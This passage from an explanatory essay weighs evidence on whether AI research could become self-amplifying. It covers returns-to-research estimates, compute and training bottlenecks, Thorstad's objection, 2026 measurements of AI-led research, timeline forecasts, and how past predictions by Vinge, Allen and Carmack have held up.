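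| Solvers for true-or-false logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Image recognition is probably the most relevant, and its estimates range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch measured effort in that field crudely, by counting people who had published papers on the subject. The last row is rougher still. It divides a typical 28% yearly improvement in algorithms by the 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

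Eth and Davidson raise these estimates because the estimates omit scaffolds and new abilities, each of which might double r. Their best guess for r is then 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more computing power every year, and the researchers in their model would not. They give a software explosion a 30 to 60% chance under the conditions they assume. Since the doublings and the reduction are both judgements, the data don't establish whether r is above or below 1.

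### Experiments, training runs and human work

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how well research labour can substitute for computing power. In their main model, a company could make up for a shortage of chips with more research labour. When they assumed that experiments have to grow along with the largest models, labour could hardly substitute for chips at all, so even a million extra researchers would add little without more chips. Their data were limited, and the two results show how much depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments.

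There is some reason to think they might be. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. More efficient software also makes each experiment cheaper. But some improvements work only on a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms multiplied efficiency by 2.5 a year for the largest models and by only 1.5 for small ones. In their extreme example, capability is

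C = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until the company gets more chips.

Training time would also delay an intelligence explosion, but would not necessarily prevent it if developers could keep shortening the runs. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, even an endless series would finish in 2/(1 − 0.9), or 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, the series would finish in 8 months. However, developers would have to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs, leaving less for improving the models.

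The remaining limit is work that only people can do. If AI did 95% of research instantly, research would go at most 20 times as fast, by the arithmetic Brooks used for programming. Comparing AI labour with human labour is difficult even in theory. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour in research, and leaves experiments and training for later work.

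Agents failed to satisfy the researchers who wrote two machine learning papers, which suggests that choosing what to try may be among the last tasks to be automated. But Cunningham and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

### Thorstad's objection

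In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that they would then improve faster and faster until they were thousands of times more intelligent than people. He argues that such a claim needs very strong evidence because rapid growth usually ends. For example, a well-known 1960 paper fitted a curve to historical world population and predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026. It is actually a little over 8 billion, and its growth is slowing.

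Thorstad's main reason is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced over 40 approved drugs, and in the 2000s it produced less than one. Chips are another example. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as much research as at the start.

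The chip figures support him less than they seem to. An 18-fold rise over about 21 doublings means each doubling took roughly 14% more effort than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 5 in Eth and Davidson's model. If every doubling had also doubled the research workforce, each would have taken only 57% as long as the one before. An explosion is therefore possible even with diminishing returns, provided they diminish slowly enough.

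Naam points out that Intel uses its own processors and tens of thousands of people to design better processors, yet the time per doubling has stayed about the same. The example shows that a technology can contribute to its own improvement for decades without causing runaway growth. It is less informative about a technology that could replace the engineers.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the quantities that drive it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. But chess ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent scores about ten times as many points against them, and one rated 800 above scores about a hundred times as many. Whether progress looks linear or exponential therefore depends on the scale. METR's time horizon, published after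 Thorstad's paper, has grown exponentially, though so have the computing power and money behind it.

Thorstad's replies to earlier arguments are more convincing. The philosopher David Chalmers had claimed that more intelligent designers always produce proportionately more intelligent machines, and cited the difference between Turing and an average person. Thorstad answers that one case from the earliest days of computing can't show that the pattern will last. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.

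Thorstad makes a similar reply to Nick Bostrom, who suggested that an AI might improve quickly by reading the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad grants that it might, but points out that it can only do this once. His objection is a good reason not to assume that r stays above 1 for long. It hardly affects forecasts of when general intelligence first arrives, unless those forecasts rely on a feedback loop.

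### What researchers measured in 2026

Anthropic says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The company has not found a sustained doubling of its rate of progress. These results are consistent, because even if that 26% had taken no time, research would have gone only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether a gain in AI ability speeds up research enough to produce the next gain without extra people or chips. Algorithmic efficiency and the research effort behind it have both roughly tripled each year, so each doubling of efficiency has gone with a doubling of effort. A doubling of efficiency also adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch index. This feedback loop therefore sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain in AI ability is enough to double research effort, which works out at about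 15% for each point.

One estimate of the actual productivity gain per point comes from comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. Anthropic's engineers had reported that a recent Claude model made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that gain is 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about half, and if companies stopped adding people and chips, each doubling would take about a third longer than the last.

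The engineers were judging their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4% per point. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise it again. OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months. Their conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining is reasonable, but the margin is small compared with the uncertainty, and they expect the 9% to rise.

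Overall progress shows no clear jump so far. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, which is close to the earlier trend. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Naam read the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat.

However, a steady trend doesn't rule out a feedback loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the loop with the rate at which research gets harder, much as epidemiologists ask how many people each patient infects. An epidemic can be growing while cases are still few, and AI research could likewise become self-amplifying before anyone notices an acceleration. Progress can also be fast without self-amplification if companies keep adding people and chips.

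A loop might also speed up only some kinds of work. AI can already improve code whose speed a computer can test, but it may be much worse at finding new ways to learn. If AI speeds up only one stage of training, the gains stop once the other stages take nearly all the time. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt" and think that, in the near future, easily tested skills are more likely to accelerate than general ability.

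### Current forecasts

Forecasts of when general intelligence will arrive differ by more than twenty years, partly because forecasters define it differently. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has two well-known questions. The easier one, about "weakly general" AI, requires a single system to pass a fairly easy Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam, understand ambiguous pronouns and learn an old Atari game from less than 100 hours of play. The harder one requires a long Turing test with expert judges, strong results in programming and other subjects, and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from instructions.

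In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute published its panel's forecasts about an AI that is better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

| Forecaster | What must happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
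| Jack Clark of Anthropic, May 2026 | an AI that could build its own successor without people | 60% chance by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | the harder question, including the model car | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | better than 90% of professionals at all non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | the same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The forecasts in the last two rows are conditional on most of the panel agreeing that such an AI exists before 2100. The panel's median estimate for that is 80%, so the experts' median of 2050 implies only about a 40% chance by that year, which makes their forecast even later than it looks. However, the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

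The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI surpasses human programmers in early 2027. Its forecasts centre on an "automated coder", a system that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. If that pace continued, horizons would grow from 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to a working month in mid-2027 and a working year in the second half of 2028. Even a one-year horizon wouldn't show that a company could replace all its programmers.

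Definitions can't explain the whole gap. If an AI could build its own successor in 2028 and r were well above 1, its successors should be able to do the remaining office jobs long before 2050. Someone who accepts both dates must think that the loop is weak, that progress in AI research won't carry over to other work, or that people will slow it down. Forecasters consider a sharp acceleration fairly unlikely. In August 2025, METR asked a panel how likely it was that effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

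### How earlier predictions stand

The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. That deadline passed in 2023, so he was wrong about the date. Naam, who quotes Vinge in an older post, underestimated the incentive to build strong AI. He expected little work on it because companies would gain nothing from a machine with its own feelings and opinions. Leading AI companies have since doubled or tripled their staff each year, and they haven't had to settle whether their products have feelings.

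AI Impacts summarises Allen's prediction as no human-level AI by 2045, which is still nineteen years away. He has been right so far that scientists would neither fully understand the brain nor copy one. His view that AI research wasn't improving exponentially has been much less accurate, since both the computing power behind the models and the length of the tasks they can complete have grown exponentially. Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply a better than 60% chance that he is right about 2045, while Metaculus's forecast implies that human-level AI will probably arrive more than a decade before then.

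Carmack's forecast of "signs of life" by 2030 is harder to score because he didn't define the term precisely. An AI that can work out the rules of unfamiliar games would satisfy many people, but today's leading models don't meet his own standard of lifelong learning because their weights normally stay fixed while people use them. Even if he is right about the date, he may have been wrong about the route, because he expected a few forgotten ideas in a small program, while large companies made most of the progress by scaling up language models. He also gave at least a 40% chance that nothing would show signs of life by 2030, so a miss would not count heavily against his judgement.
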